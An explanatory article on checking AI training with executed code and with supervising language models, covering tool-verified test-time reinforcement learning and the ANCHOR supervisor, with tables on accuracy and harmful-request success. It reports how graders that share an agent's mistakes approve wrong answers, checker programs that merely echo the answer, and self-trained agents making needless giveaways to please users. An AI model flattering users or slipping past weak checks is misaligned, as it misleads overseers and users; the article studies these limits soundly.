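TTRL normally uses no outside information, and fixes that reuse the model's own answers can't reliably detect a mistake those answers share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* therefore adds executed code to the vote. For each response, a second model writes a short Python program to work out the answer. If the program's result matches the response, the response gets extra votes, five in the best-performing setting; otherwise it keeps one vote. Training then rewards responses that match the answer with the most votes.

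In the earlier example, 221 beats 199 by five votes to two. If the programs all count correctly, 199 gets ten votes and wins. But the second model was much less reliable than such programs. About 73 to 75 per cent of its verdicts were right, and fewer than 40 per cent of the responses it approved were correct. It was a little more than twice as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one.

Suppose right answers pass the checker half the time and wrong ones a fifth of the time. If a response that passes counts as five votes and one that fails counts as one, a right response is worth 3 votes on average and a wrong one 1.8. Between two answers, the right one then needs more than 37.5 per cent of the responses to win on average, instead of more than half. Many right answers that would otherwise lose narrowly would now win, but in the example the wrong answer, 221, would still win on average,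 by 9 votes to 6.

The method beat ordinary TTRL in all 15 comparisons across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, but many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The table shows the results by difficulty for one small Qwen model on MATH-500.

| Difficulty level | TTRL | With executed code | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 95.0% | 95.2% | 0.2 |
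| 2 | 88.0% | 88.2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 85.0% | 87.3% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 69.7% | 72.0% | 2.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | 47.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 |

The researchers emphasise that the relative gain grows with difficulty, but the gain in percentage points levels off from level 3. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, the same model's score rose from 15.8 to 20.8 per cent, equivalent to one or two more problems out of 30.

Running code changed the winning answer in 5.4 per cent of cases on AIME 2024, 10.75 per cent on AMC and 12.87 per cent on MATH-500. These figures include any changes from right to wrong, so they don't show how often the method corrected a wrong majority. Wrong majorities were most common on the hardest problems, yet AIME had the lowest rate of change, so most of its wrong majorities must have gone unchanged.

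The method did best when a reliable solver replaced the Python programs. In one test, the model had to work out whether each of two characters always tells the truth or always lies. Ordinary TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 per cent, while checking the responses with a logic solver raised it to 78.5 per cent. Such a puzzle has only four possible answers, so the drop under ordinary TTRL also fits the prediction that votes go wrong more often when a question has few possible answers.

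A weak second model can make the results worse. When a model with only half a billion parameters wrote the programs, average accuracy fell from 15.7 to 14.3 per cent. Some of its programs did no calculation and printed the answer from the response they were supposed to check. Running code is an external check only if the program works out the answer independently.

Checking all 64 responses used 61 per cent more tokens than ordinary TTRL. Checking only 16 used 60 per cent fewer and reached 20.0 per cent on AIME, so the checks can save more tokens than they use. Running the programs took less than 1 per cent of the training time.

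### Supervision by another language model

For many tasks nobody can write an evaluator, so engineers ask another language model to judge the agent's work. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent and a grader each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, and the grader accepts answers that match its own. The table assumes they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

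| Overlap in their mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 6% |
| Half of each model's mistakes shared | 70% | 10% | 12.5% |
| All mistakes shared | 80% | 20% | 20% |

If all their mistakes overlap, the grader accepts everything and the check achieves nothing. The grader's accuracy is the same in all three rows, so a standard test of the grader alone would not reveal the difference.

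The experiments with executed code provide some indirect evidence that a different model isn't always a much better checker, at least when code does the calculation. When the small Qwen mathematics model wrote its own checking programs, its score on AIME rose by only 0.9 points, compared with 5.0 when a separate coding model wrote them. But a Llama model gained 3.6 points by checking itself and 3.8 with the coding model, which came from the Qwen family. The Qwen mathematics model may have gained less from checking itself because it was bad at writing code, rather than because it repeated its own mistakes.

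*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to supervise agents that train themselves. In these systems, one agent invents programming tasks, another solves them, and both learn from whether the code gives the right result. The supervisor reads their tasks, reasoning and code, and statistics on how often the code succeeded. It criticises their work without giving solutions, and a summary of its criticism goes into the agents' instructions for the next step. The rewards stay the same, so the supervisor mainly changes which attempts the agents make.

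The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over three safety tests. One version used a fixed set of safety instructions instead of a supervisor.

| Model | Before self-training | After self-training | With fixed instructions | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
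| Qwen3-8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |

The supervisor helped more than the fixed instructions did, but the smallest model was still much less safe than before it trained itself. Programming and mathematics scores changed little, with some going up and others down.

The largest gain was on a test adapted from Shao and colleagues' biased histories, such as the one that favours refunds. Self-training reduced the share of cases that Qwen3-8B handled properly from 61 to 34 per cent, and the supervisor raised it to 73 per cent. However, the supervisor had been instructed to look for unnecessary giveaways and other attempts to please users, which is close to what the test measures. The gain may not extend to faults that its instructions don't cover.

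Shi and colleagues also removed each kind of feedback in turn. Removing the statistics on whether the code succeeded lowered performance on five measures by an average of 14.3 per cent, while removing comments on the agents' plans lowered it by only 3.1 per cent. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on the results of running code, so the experiment doesn't show how well a supervisor would do without those results.

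Supervision made each training step at most about 16 per cent longer, but it also needed extra hardware. For all but the largest model, the supervisor ran on four of the eight graphics chips, as many as the training itself used. Reviewing only 30 to 40 per cent of the material gave most of the benefit and would take less computation.

The supervisor and the agents were all Qwen models, so they could well share some mistakes. A stronger model from another developer reviewed a sample of the supervisor's comments and judged 87 to 96 per cent of them correct. This suggests the supervisor seldom raised false alarms, but the score doesn't account for mistakes it overlooked. To measure shared mistakes, an engineer could collect answers the agent is known to have got wrong and count how many the supervisor approves. If it approves a much larger share of these than of wrong answers from an unrelated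 model, the supervisor and the agent probably share misconceptions.
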